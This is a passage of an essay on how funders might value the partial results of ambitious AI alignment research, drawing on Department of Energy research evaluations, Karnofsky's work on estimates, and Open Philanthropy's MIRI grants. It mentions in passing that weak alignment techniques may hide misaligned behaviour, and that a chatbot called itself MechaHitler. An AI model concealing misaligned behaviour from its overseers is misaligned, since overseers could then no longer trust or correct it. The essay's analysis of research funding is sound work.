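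Not knowing where the threshold lies can make partial progress valuable again. If alignment might be anywhere from easy to impossible, any advance beyond current techniques could turn out to be enough. Olah concludes that researchers should support any method that goes beyond what others would do anyway and reduces risk in some scenarios. However, this value comes from the chance of complete success. A funder who has already counted that chance in the 2% for a complete solution should not count it again in the 10 basis points for a partial one.

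Competition between companies can also create a threshold. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model in which developers can accept more risk in exchange for better performance. A safety breakthrough lets them build either the same systems at lower risk or more powerful systems at the old level of risk, and a company that wants to beat its rivals may choose the more powerful systems. Economists call this risk compensation. Drivers who wear seat belts may drive a little faster, and the belts still save lives, but in the AI model competition can cancel the whole safety benefit.

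The benefit returns once further performance becomes prohibitively expensive for companies. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, small safety improvements may therefore do nothing until safety is cheap enough for companies to reach that point. They are most useful when companies care little about safety, because such companies have already reached it. The model can produce a higher total risk after a breakthrough, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

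### When partial success does harm

Under other arguments, partial success can have a negative value. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), the researcher Wei Dai distinguishes safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can see from those they overlook or do not understand. Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while it has obvious unsolved problems. Solving only those problems can therefore have negative expected value, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones. On this argument, making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

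The argument requires that leaders would actually wait. One commenter doubted this, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. If companies release systems with obvious flaws anyway, fixing the flaws does not bring the release forward by much. Dai also cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's reply that work on visible problems can build the knowledge and skills needed for less visible ones. That would be a positive byproduct, which a funder would have to weigh against the harm of an earlier release.

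Partial success can also mislead people about how safe they are. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Martin adds that an insufficient technique may conceal misaligned behaviour while making AI more useful and capable. Nobody knows in advance which techniques are insufficient, so researchers who disagree about how hard alignment is can disagree about whether the same project helps at all.

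The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) take this reasoning further in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only make her fall from higher up, so a bystander should refuse. They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk if a disaster is certain eventually, disasters are worse when AI is more powerful, and the measures delay the first one until AI is more powerful.

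Certainty is a strong assumption, and relaxing it shows how much the argument depends on the numbers. Let L be the harm from a low fall, H the harm from a high one and q the chance that the chalk gets the climber safely to the top. Without chalk the expected harm is L, and with chalk it is (1 − q) × H, so chalk helps if

q > 1 − L/H

If a high fall is twice as bad as a low one, chalk helps when it gives the climber more than a 50% chance of reaching the top. If a high fall is ten times as bad, the chance must be more than 90%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI safety can become that reliable, because safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment and because near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than damage is to cause.

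They also consider the reply that some measures work like a safety net, which limits the damage from a fall without helping anyone climb. This distinction is useful for valuing byproducts, because there is a much stronger case for assigning a positive value to a tool for containing a misbehaving system than to one that removes the visible faults keeping the system off the market.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) offers a parallel from regulation. It models one company that develops a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the second company can make the final product less safe than no rules would, while appropriate standards for both companies make it safer.

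A ladder can include outcomes that increase risk, so grading outcomes does not always favour the programme with more byproducts. If the method for weaker systems encourages companies to deploy an unsafe system and so increases risk by 10 basis points, the total becomes 2.00 − 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.80, less than the 2.00 from the complete solution alone. A funder who is unsure might give the method a 70% chance of reducing risk by 10 basis points and a 30% chance of increasing it by 20. The method's average value is then 1 basis point, and the programme's total is 2.68, which is below the minimum.

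### Scoring progress in log-odds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who considers humanity very unlikely to survive advanced AI, proposed a different scale in 2022. He suggested judging work by how much it improves the log-odds of survival. If the chance of survival is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and each doubling of the odds counts as one bit. This makes progress visible even when success remains improbable, and it values the same reduction in risk very differently depending on the starting point:

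| Chance of survival | Gain in basis points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 100 | 1.01 |
| From 50% to 51% | 100 | 0.06 |
| From 98% to 99% | 100 | 1.01 |

Bits are a better unit for crediting projects when their effects multiply, and basis points are better when their effects add. Suppose that survival has a 1% chance and that two projects each double the odds. Each adds exactly one bit, but the first adds 98 basis points and the second adds 190, so the credit in basis points depends on which came first. If each project instead adds 100 basis points regardless of the other, the first is worth 1.01 bits and the second only 0.60.

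Bits cause a more serious problem when a funder averages over uncertain outcomes. If the chance of survival is 1%, a moonshot might have a 10% chance of raising it to 11% and otherwise change nothing, while a safer project would certainly raise it to 1.5%. The moonshot is better for survival, with an average chance of 2%, but it averages only 0.36 bits, compared with 0.59 for the safer project. When survival is already likely, the bias favors the moonshot instead. Starting from 90%, a 10% chance of reaching 99% averages more bits than a certain rise to 91%, although it adds slightly less to the average chance of survival.

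Yudkowsky has defended log-odds as a guide to short-term choices, comparing their use to how a gambler stakes only part of their money because there will be more bets later. He agrees that the long-run aim is the highest absolute chance of survival. An outcome ladder meant to measure that chance should therefore use basis points. A funder who prefers bits can convert the final probability of survival, but should not multiply each rung's bits by its probability and add the results.

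## The view that failed and unfinished research needs its own account

In the four-rung ladder, a programme that left only useful byproducts was worth 1.2 basis points. That figure combined tools with trained people and didn't show how certain each benefit was. A funder can check whether engineers use a tool, but can only guess whether a concept will ever help anyone. Some evaluators therefore keep a separate record of what research produces short of full success, sorted by how certain the benefits are.

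The fullest worked example comes from energy research. The US Congress asked what the country had gained from the Department of Energy's research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels since 1978. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, answered in *Energy Research at DOE* (2001). The report reviewed programmes that had cost $22.3 billion, including work on better windows and refrigerators and projects that the committee classed as failures, such as a Stirling engine for cars.

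### The benefits matrix

The committee recorded the results of each programme in a table of three rows and three columns, which it called a benefits matrix. The rows are the department's public goals:

- Economic benefits are increases in the value of the goods and services that the economy can produce under normal conditions.
- Environmental benefits are improvements in the quality of the environment, such as lower emissions.
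- Security benefits are reductions in the probability or severity of abnormal events, such as an interruption in oil supplies.

The columns show how likely the country is to receive the benefit. Realized benefits are almost certain, because the technology is finished and conditions favour its use. Options benefits come from finished technologies that are not economical today but might become so if, for example, fuel prices rose or pollution rules became stricter. Knowledge benefits are anything else of value that the research produced.

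Two judgements determine the column, one about the technology and one about economic and policy conditions. The rule is in the National Academies' *Framework for the Study*, the chapter that explains the committee's method:

| Conditions for commercial use | Technology developed | Still in development | Development failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will be favourable | Realized | Knowledge | Knowledge |
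| Might become favourable | Options | Knowledge | Knowledge |
| Will not become favourable | Knowledge | Knowledge | Knowledge |

Seven of the nine combinations lead to the knowledge column, which holds work in progress, failures, and technical successes that nobody will adopt. A technology can also have entries in several columns. The department's research on oil and gas drilling, for instance, has economic entries in all three.

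### How the rules limit double counting

Knowledge benefits include only value "over and above" the benefits in the other two columns. For example, the committee regarded the department's advanced gas turbines as a finished option whose use depended on a change in the energy market. Engineers had also learned from the turbine programme about making ceramics, cooling turbine parts and protecting coatings from sulphur. That learning belongs in the knowledge column only if it is useful for something besides the turbines, because their value already includes the learning that went into building them.

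The row definitions also prevent overlap. If a new filter lets power stations meet an existing pollution limit more cheaply, the saving is an economic benefit. The filter has an environmental benefit only if it makes the air cleaner than it would otherwise have been. Losses avoided during an oil crisis count as security benefits, because the economic row covers only normal conditions.

These rules apply within one programme's matrix. They do not stop two programmes from each claiming the same discovery.

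### What would have happened anyway

The committee measured economic benefits against the next best alternative, the proven technology a buyer would otherwise have chosen. This is often better than the technology in general use. Suppose a new refrigerator uses 500 units of electricity a year, a typical one in use uses 900, and the best rival in the shops uses 600. The benefit of the new model is 100 units a year, not 400. According to the National Research Council, the department had overstated the benefits of its research on low-e windows, whose glass reduces heat loss, by comparing them with the windows in general use.

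Even a technology with no rival today would probably get one eventually. The committee therefore assumed that the department's research had brought each technology to market five years earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. It counted the benefits over the full useful life of equipment installed by 2000 or expected to be installed by 2005, and ignored later installations. If each year's installations save $10 million over their lifetimes, bringing a technology forward by five years is worth $50 million, even if people go on installing it for decades.

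The five-year figure was a convention, not a measurement. Later panels thought five to ten years might be right for lighting, and used 15 for capturing carbon dioxide. A programme's credit can therefore double or triple depending on an assumption that is hard to test.

Industry had also paid for much of the research. In most cases, the committee found no reliable way to calculate the department's share of the benefits, so it described what would not have happened without the department and made a cautious judgement.

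### Windfalls and spin-offs

The committee's rules are inconsistent about unplanned benefits. Its economic rules usually exclude improvements unrelated to a programme's objectives. The committee considered these a random result of investment, since spending the money elsewhere might also have produced windfalls. But its definition of knowledge benefits allows unanticipated spin-offs that are not closely related to the original research.

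The conflict did little harm in practice because the committee put no dollar figures in the knowledge column, so it could describe a spin-off there without adding to the total. The conflict would matter to a funder who wanted to assign dollar values to that column, since a windfall excluded from the economic row could then be counted as knowledge. The reason for excluding windfalls applies to the knowledge column too. If a safer $20 million project would probably have produced spin-offs of similar value, the moonshot's spin-offs are no reason to prefer it.

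### What the committee found

The committee compared costs with realized economic benefits, in 1999 dollars:

| Programmes | Cost ($ billion) | Realized economic benefits ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency, 1978–2000 | about 7 | about 30 |
| Fossil energy, 1978–1986 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Fossil energy, 1986–2000 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

Most of the $30 billion came from three fairly small projects on buildings. The committee examined only 17 efficiency programmes, which cost $1.6 billion, but it compared their savings with the whole $7 billion. The comparison therefore includes the cost of everything else the department tried, which is the right test for a portfolio that depends on a few successes. The committee also valued the environmental benefits of both areas of research at roughly $60 billion to $90 billion.

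The study described what engineers had learned about turbines, oil reservoirs and seismic imaging, but put no monetary value on that knowledge. It concluded that no defensible measure existed for the full range of the programmes' results. *Physics Today*, in its *Energy Research Report* (2001), summarised the verdict as being that the research was worth the money, especially if more than direct economic benefits counted.

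The missing prices made no difference for energy efficiency, because the savings were already four times the cost. They matter more for the early fossil energy programmes, whose realized economic benefits fell $2.6 billion short of their cost. Anyone who defends those programmes has to argue that their environmental, security, options and knowledge benefits were worth at least that much. The matrix lists these benefits but does not show whether they were.

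The committee did put a dollar value on information in one case. It counted among the realized benefits of fossil energy research the costs that the country avoided because research had shown that stricter regulation of some wastes and emissions was unnecessary. These findings had affected a decision whose cost economists could estimate, which is rarely true of a concept that might be useful one day.

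The committee regarded failed projects as a normal part of good research and thought a programme without any would be too conservative. However, this supports funding a varied portfolio more than it supports assigning any particular value to a failure.

### Estimating benefits in advance

A funder choosing between proposals cannot wait twenty years to see which column each result belongs in. Congress later asked for a method that would work in advance, and the National Research Council developed one in *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase One)* (2005).

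The method uses a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice or uncertain event. The tree first branches on whether the government funds the programme. Later branches cover the possible technical results, including partial successes, and then the chances that people will adopt the technology. Evaluators estimate the benefit at the end of each path and calculate the expected value with and without the programme. The difference is the programme's expected benefit.

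The committee illustrated this with invented figures for a lighting programme. Funding the programme raises the chance that American companies develop a very efficient lamp from 0% to 10%, and the chance of a moderately efficient one from 30% to 50%. The expected benefit to the country is $3,136 million with the programme and $2,323 million without it, so the programme is worth $813 million. Crediting it with the full $3,136 million would value it at almost four times that amount.

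The committee subtracted one branch from the other instead of assuming a fixed five years. If a programme only speeds up a technology, the benefits still arrive on the branch without the programme, but later. The committee also discounted future benefits by 3% a year, which the 2001 review had not done, so $100,000 received in 30 years counts as $41,000.

The probabilities come from panels of experts. Each member first fills in a questionnaire alone, then discusses the answers with the others and may revise them. The committee recommended reporting the average together with the full range, rather than forcing a consensus, because averages of such forecasts tend to have smaller errors than individual forecasts.

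Every panel considered the same three futures: the government's standard forecast, high oil and gas prices, and limits on carbon emissions. These cover much of what the options column had. For example, a technology that pays only under carbon limits has zero value in the standard forecast but a positive value in the future with limits. The committee advised against assigning probabilities to the futures, so policymakers have to decide how seriously to take each one.

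The knowledge column has no such replacement. The 2005 method gives no credit for knowledge because it was designed for applied research, where knowledge is considered only a by-product, and the committee values failure at zero in its examples.

### One programme, two estimates

Two panels estimated the value of the same programme, which aimed to capture carbon dioxide from power stations and store it underground. The department's goal was to do this by 2012 while raising the cost of electricity by no more than 10%.

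In 2005, a National Research Council panel of ten experts calculated that achieving the programme's planned cost reduction in full and on time would be worth about $120 billion if the government limited carbon emissions. The panel's members also gave probabilities for achieving none, a third, two-thirds or all of the reduction by 2012, 2017 and 2022, which makes 64 possible paths. On one path, the programme achieves a third of the reduction by 2012 and two-thirds from 2017, for a benefit of $74 billion.

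None of the ten panellists gave any probability to full success by 2012, so an estimate that counted only the stated goal would have been zero. Their estimates of the expected benefit ranged from $11 billion to $73 billion. On average, they gave an 82% probability that a safe form of storage would be available. After adjusting for this, the average expected benefit was $35 billion.

Two years later, a new panel put the figure at $3.5 billion. The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007), which includes the panel's report, attributes most of the difference to accounting more strictly for competing technologies and for what would happen without the department.

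The new panel assumed a tax of $100 per ton of carbon and reasoned that this would lead companies to do much of the research themselves. It expected carbon capture to add 24% to the cost of electricity in 2017 with the department's research and 28% without it, whereas the department had assumed 57% without it. The panel also thought the research would raise the chance of the public and regulators accepting large-scale storage from 66% to 77%.

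The programme still looked worthwhile, with benefits four times its expected cost of $875 million, but the estimate had fallen by nine-tenths. A correction of that size would reduce the supporters' 2.0 basis points for byproducts to 0.2. Fewer companies and governments pay for similar work in alignment than in energy, so the correction for alignment might be much smaller. Still, supporters who compare a tool with having no tool are making the same mistake the department made with its windows.

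### When the smaller budget looks better

Another 2005 panel got an odd result because it left out partial success. It evaluated research on light-emitting diodes (LEDs) under two possible budgets, $50 million a year for 10 years or $25 million a year for 20 years. The National Research Council reported an expected economic benefit of between $37 billion and $50 billion, and the panel's inputs show that the higher figure belongs to the smaller yearly budget.

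For the larger budget, the panel multiplied $134 billion of benefits by a 40% chance of reaching the department's ambitious efficiency goal and a 70% chance that people would buy the lamps as expected, which gave about $37 billion. The smaller budget had a more modest goal, worth $84 billion. With an 85% chance of reaching it and the same 70% chance of sales, its expected benefit was about $50 billion.

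Yet the panel thought that more money would make every level of efficiency more likely. The larger budget had a 90% chance of reaching at least the modest goal, but its estimate left out the value of results that fell between the modest goal and the ambitious one. If those results, which have a 50% probability, are also worth $84 billion, they add about $30 billion and bring the larger budget's estimated value to $67 billion. Counting only the headline outcome can therefore make a programme look worse because its goal is more ambitious.

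The National Research Council reported that several of the 2007 panels found programmes had very little chance of meeting their goals on schedule but could still produce significant benefits. By contrast, it noted, the department's efficiency office published estimates that made no allowance for the risk of missing its goals.

The 2007 committee recommended that panels describe benefits outside its three rows in the accompanying text and keep them out of the matrix, so that programmes would remain comparable. This may have mattered for one programme, which researched how to connect small local power sources to buildings and the grid. The research would cost $205 million to complete, and the National Research Council reported expected savings of only $46 million to $83 million, depending on the future assumed. The panel that studied the programme believed that federal research in this field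 also encouraged states to fund similar programmes, but the table of results has no figure for that benefit.

### Alignment research in three columns

The matrix can be adapted to alignment by replacing commercial conditions with the question of whether AI developers would use a result. Three typical byproducts would then go into different columns:

| What the programme leaves | Comparable energy result | Column |
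|---|---|---|
| A tool that safety teams already use | Low-e glass | Realized |
| A finished method that nobody has adopted | Power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it | Options |
| Concepts from an abandoned research agenda | The Stirling engine for cars | Knowledge |

Developers might leave a finished method unused because it makes their models slower or less capable. A new law or a serious accident could change their minds. If there is a 10% chance that this happens, and the method would then reduce risk by 4 basis points more than the next best alternative, its option value is 0.4 basis points. The concepts the research produces are harder to value because nobody can say what would make them useful.

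The sorting works only if the funder places each result separately. The committee designed its matrix for whole programmes with a clear technical objective. If a funder applied the rule to a moonshot that missed its goal, everything would go into the knowledge column, including a tool in daily use. ARIA's toolkit would be hard to place this way because the programme behind it changed its plan partway through.

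Alignment benefits also cannot be known with the certainty that the realized column implies. A homeowner can measure how much heating a better window saves, but a funder who can count the teams using a safety tool cannot observe a catastrophe that the tool prevented. In the committee's terms, existential risk belongs in the security row, because it concerns the probability of a rare event. Security benefits were among the hardest to price, and in 2007 the committee advised panels to report them as quantities of oil and gas instead of dollars. The nearest equivalent for an alignment tool might be the number of teams using it, which is useful evidence but does not measure a reduction in risk.

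Options may also expire sooner in alignment research. A power station design can still be usable years later, when fuel prices have changed, but an alignment method may stop working on new models before any developer has a reason to adopt it.

Trained researchers, the largest byproduct in the running example, have no obvious place in the committee's framework. The committee defined knowledge benefits as scientific knowledge and technological concepts, and it refused to count new jobs because spending the money elsewhere would also have created jobs. Training differs from employment because people keep their skills after a programme ends. A funder could add a column for training, but would have to apply the next-best-alternative test there too.

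Under the 2005 rules, the running example would be worth at most 2.5 basis points: 2.0 for the headline outcome and up to 0.5 for the tool, if the two do not overlap and nobody else would have built something similar. The concepts and the researchers would appear only in the accompanying text. The programme needs 3.0 to meet the funder's minimum, so the funder would have to decide, without a figure from the matrix, whether the concepts and researchers are worth at least another 0.5.

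## The view that byproducts should be judged and not calculated

Some funders would weigh the running example's concepts and researchers without putting a figure on either. If nobody has evidence for a figure such as 0.5 for the concepts, the funder learns nothing by adding it and may make the total less accurate, even though the figure looks informative.

### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

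Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, made the general case in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). The essay criticises donors who multiply several guesses together and treat the product as the value of a gift. Suppose a passer-by could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that donating the $1,000 to medical research instead would save two lives. Taking the guess literally would mean letting the child drown.

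Even a guess that is as likely to be too low as too high needs adjusting, because people usually know something about similar cases before they see the estimate. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate adjusts its ratings by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88.

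Estimates of a charity's value do not come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses Bayes's rule with two bell curves. One is the prior, which describes what the funder believed before seeing the estimate and has a mean of m and a standard deviation of s. The other describes the likely error in the new estimate, X, and has a standard deviation of e. The adjusted value is

(m × e² + X × s²) / (e² + s²)

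The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result is to the prior. Suppose that experience of similar programmes leads a funder to expect byproducts worth 0.4 basis points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The supporters of the running example then present their estimate of 2.0:

| Standard deviation of the supporters' error | Adjusted value of byproducts (basis points) | Total with the headline's 2.0 |
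|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.68 | 3.68 |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 3.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 2.72 |
| 1.6 | 0.49 | 2.49 |

The supporters' estimate is the same in all four rows, but the programme meets the funder's minimum of 3.0 only in the first two.

Karnofsky also objects to arbitrary discounts, such as multiplying a doubtful estimate by 10%. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate X has an error as large as X, the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 then becomes about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the more extravagant claim deserves less credit. Multiplying by 10% would instead give 1 and 100, which still favors the larger claim.

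Karnofsky does not recommend using the formula routinely, because the prior depends on which cases the funder chooses for comparison. The funder could compare an alignment tool with other alignment tools, with research software in general or with everything it has supported. David Barry, a reader of the essay, showed how much such choices matter. Barry took an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed it reflected the best 5% of charities. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if most charities' cost-effectiveness spanned four orders of magnitude, but for $260 if it spanned only one. Karnofsky concluded that very rough formulas lose more in accuracy than they gain in transparency, and preferred to state an intuition openly and let others challenge it.

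The philosopher Toby Ord replied that this is an argument against calculating expected values badly, and is compatible with choosing the option with the highest correctly calculated value. Ord also doubted that bell curves suit the most extreme cases. A reader of a follow-up post by GiveWell similarly objected that a bell-curve prior rules out hugely valuable projects by assumption. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a true value above 10 is about one in 10²³, which is too small for any realistic evidence to overcome. A lognormal prior makes the problem less severe.

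This objection protects moonshots' headline outcomes more than their byproducts, since few people expect a software tool to be thousands of times better than a typical one. But Karnofsky's argument also applies to the headline outcome. In the running example, the 2% chance of success and the 100 basis points are both guesses, and a funder may have better evidence that engineers will use the tool than that the chance of success is 2% rather than 0.5%. Someone who dismisses the byproduct figures as too vague should be at least as suspicious of the headline estimate of 2.0 basis points.

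### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even if each estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated. This is because choosing the highest estimate favours options that are overestimated as well as options that are good.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a funder who picks that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, but it shrinks slowly. If each option is one unit better than the next, the funder picks the best one 73% of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this average from 0.22 after finding an error in their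 simulation.

The disappointment grows with the number of options, as Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains. For 30 equally good options it is about 2 standard deviations. It also grows with the number of uncertain terms in each estimate. If the headline figure and three byproduct figures each have an independent error of 0.5 basis points, their total has an error of 1.0. The average disappointment from choosing among three equally good programmes then rises from 0.42, using the headline figure alone, to 0.85. If enthusiasm, or a lack of it, shifts all four figures in the same direction, the error could be as high as 2.0 and the disappointment 1.7.

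A funder with a fixed minimum has the same problem. Among programmes that are really worth 2.5 basis points, about 16% will appear to be worth more than 3.0 if the error is 0.5, and about 31% if it is 1.0. Adding byproduct rows can therefore increase the number of weak programmes that qualify by luck.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment like Karnofsky's. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that he reached a similar solution in an article a year after theirs. Both articles use hierarchical models, which can estimate the prior from the whole group of options being compared.

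The optimizer's curse also affects informal judgement. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that a donor who compares charities by how promising they feel is also choosing among uncertain and possibly biased impressions. A programme officer who picks the most impressive of 30 proposals should expect it to turn out somewhat worse than it seemed, whether or not they calculated its value.

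### Weighing several perspectives

Karnofsky argues for judgement in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker puts every consideration into one model and accepts the answer. A cluster thinker compares the conclusions from several separate perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the organisation's track record, and gives more weight to perspectives less likely to change with further study. A very uncertain argument therefore has limited influence, however large the claimed benefit. Karnofsky accepts that this can look strange, since the observation that one charity is better run might count as much as an argument that another's goal is 200 billion times as important.

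The approach suits byproducts because Karnofsky expects that most effects of giving will be ones nobody has thought of. A model can include only the effects that someone has listed, whereas a team that has often been useful in unexpected ways may be useful again. Such a record is a reason to prefer one team to another, but it doesn't help much in deciding how many millions to give it.

Karnofsky still values calculations for investigating and debating a question. He wrote that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had probably done more to clarify its staff's views than to identify the best charities. If a calculation is reliable enough, it should determine the answer under either method.

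### The 2016 grant to MIRI

Two years later, Karnofsky was one of three Open Philanthropy staff members whose opinions decided a grant to MIRI. MIRI was founded in 2000 and had focused on technical research since 2013. Its main research agenda, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical. Much of the recent work concerned how a computer should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Few people were qualified to assess this work, so Open Philanthropy organised an extensive review.

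MIRI chose five recent papers and results, favouring newer staff at the funder's request. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the first four, with two advisers reading each paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight outside academics. The fifth result, on logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their impressions.

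The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper stood out. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers thought an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced a similar amount in one to three years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research, especially if advanced AI came soon through deep learning. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless there was much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews were weak evidence against the research.

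Open Philanthropy decided not to give $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, for a mixture of reasons:

| Reason for giving something | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| MIRI would increase the number of researchers working on AI risk, generally without taking them from better places | Byproduct |
| MIRI's unusual pessimism and methods made the field more diverse | Byproduct |
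| MIRI had done good in ways that were hard to predict, and might do so again | Byproduct |
| The reviewers might have underrated the research | Chance of headline success |
| The research might improve, partly through a new agenda on machine learning | Chance of headline success |
| Advisers and staff thought MIRI deserved support for its early work on the problem of giving AI the right values | Reward for past work |
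| MIRI's staff had spent a lot of time on the review | Compensation |
| MIRI could use the money soon and shared the funder's values | Practical advantage |

The unpredictable benefits included early support for two organisations that Open Philanthropy now funded, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC. There were also harmful byproducts. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, and saw a risk of further damage.

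Open Philanthropy thought a case could be made for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 because it felt that figure would best signal its attitude. The amount was similar to what it expected to give strong academic groups. It considered MIRI's research less valuable than theirs, but thought MIRI's other effects added substantially to its value. Byproducts therefore had a large influence on the grant, although nobody outside Open Philanthropy can tell how much of the $500,000 they account for.

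### The later grants

| Award | Amount | Period | How Open Philanthropy chose the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff judgement |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Staff judgement, aiming at half of MIRI's budget |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |

The main new evidence in 2017 was about the research itself. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* reports that an outstanding machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety had written a very positive review of the work on logical induction. The funder was still sceptical on balance, but it was more confident that the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like too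 strong an endorsement. The byproducts were still part of the case for the grant, but they were not the reason for the increase.

Half of the budget was Open Philanthropy's customary limit, not a measure of MIRI's worth. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the funder usually preferred to give no more than that, partly to protect an organisation's independence. Open Philanthropy also funded one kind of byproduct directly, with a separate $150,000 grant for a MIRI project to retrain people for AI safety work.

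For the next two awards, a committee of staff and outside advisers discussed several organisations together. Each member proposed a way to divide a fixed budget among them, and the funder averaged the proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that the funder adopted this process because staff had struggled to decide how large these grants should be and felt they were providing less oversight than they wanted. The committee ended in 2022.

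In both 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. Yet its support for MIRI had grown from $1.25 million a year under the 2017 grant to about $4.4 million a year for 2020 and 2021, including money left from the 2019 award. Most of the increase followed the growth of MIRI's plans, since MIRI (2020) put the new support at roughly 60% of its predicted budgets. Still, Open Philanthropy gave nearly the same reasons for very different amounts, so those reasons alone did not determine the amounts. MIRI scaled back its ambitions for alignment research when it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022.

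### How the funder explains speculative grants now

The funder also relies on judgement in its more recent explanations, but discusses byproducts less. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. It marked its favourite areas with a star and those with an especially high bar, including "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence", with a dagger.

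*TAIS RFP*, Open Philanthropy's accompanying guide, gives two reasons. Research of this kind had not made clear progress, and the funder might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. Applicants had to show a strong record of research on difficult problems with little feedback, explain how success would reduce risk, and argue that the central problems were solvable. The guide does not require a probability of success or a list of what would remain if the research failed. It welcomes some ideas that would cost more than current methods if they offer new perspectives on alignment, which resembles the 2016 argument from diversity.

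Open Philanthropy also considered planning grants of three or six months, during which applicants could develop a proposal, consult advisers and occasionally run a small pilot. Such grants are a sensible response to its doubts about its own expertise, because they let it learn more about a moonshot before making a much larger commitment.

Since the funder became Coefficient Giving, its technical AI safety team has continued to combine structured criteria with expert opinion. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes placements for trainees, lists write-ups on a project's importance, neglectedness and tractability, and interviews with outside experts. Other funders of alignment research work similarly. The UK AI Security Institute assessed more than 800 applications to its Alignment Project for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability.

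The sums involved have become much larger. *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety at $400 million in 2025, across 226 grants, and projects $1 billion for 2026. A funder making that many grants could record how often its grantees' tools gain users and how many trainees stay in the field. Those records would give it the prior that Karnofsky found hard to construct, at least for these intermediate results.

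### Judgements contain weights too

The main weakness of judging byproducts is that the funder still has to decide how much they matter, but doesn't have to disclose it. Approving the running example, which falls 1.0 basis point short of the minimum without its byproducts, implies that they are worth at least that much. If the funder then rejects another $20 million programme with a headline of 2.5 basis points and identical byproducts, that implies they are worth less than 0.5 basis points. These decisions contradict each other, but someone reading a careful list of pros and cons for each programme might never notice.

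Hidden weights also make double counting hard to find. In the MIRI case, the institute's early work on AI values appears both as an achievement that deserved a reward and as evidence of more unexpected benefits to come. These uses differ, so both may be legitimate. Additional researchers are also valuable partly because their research might succeed, and the chance that MIRI's research would succeed was already a separate reason for the grant. Without weights, neither Open Philanthropy's readers nor its staff could subtract the overlap. Averaging a committee's votes makes this harder, because members can agree on an amount while counting different things.

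Defenders of judgement can fairly answer that Open Philanthropy published its reasons and reservations in unusual detail, and that a table of invented numbers might have contained the same overlaps. A number can also discourage questions by looking more certain than it is. But a reader who sees 0.5 for the concepts can ask where it came from and recalculate the total with 0.1, whereas one who sees "the concepts could be valuable" can only agree or disagree.

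### When a rough number is more useful

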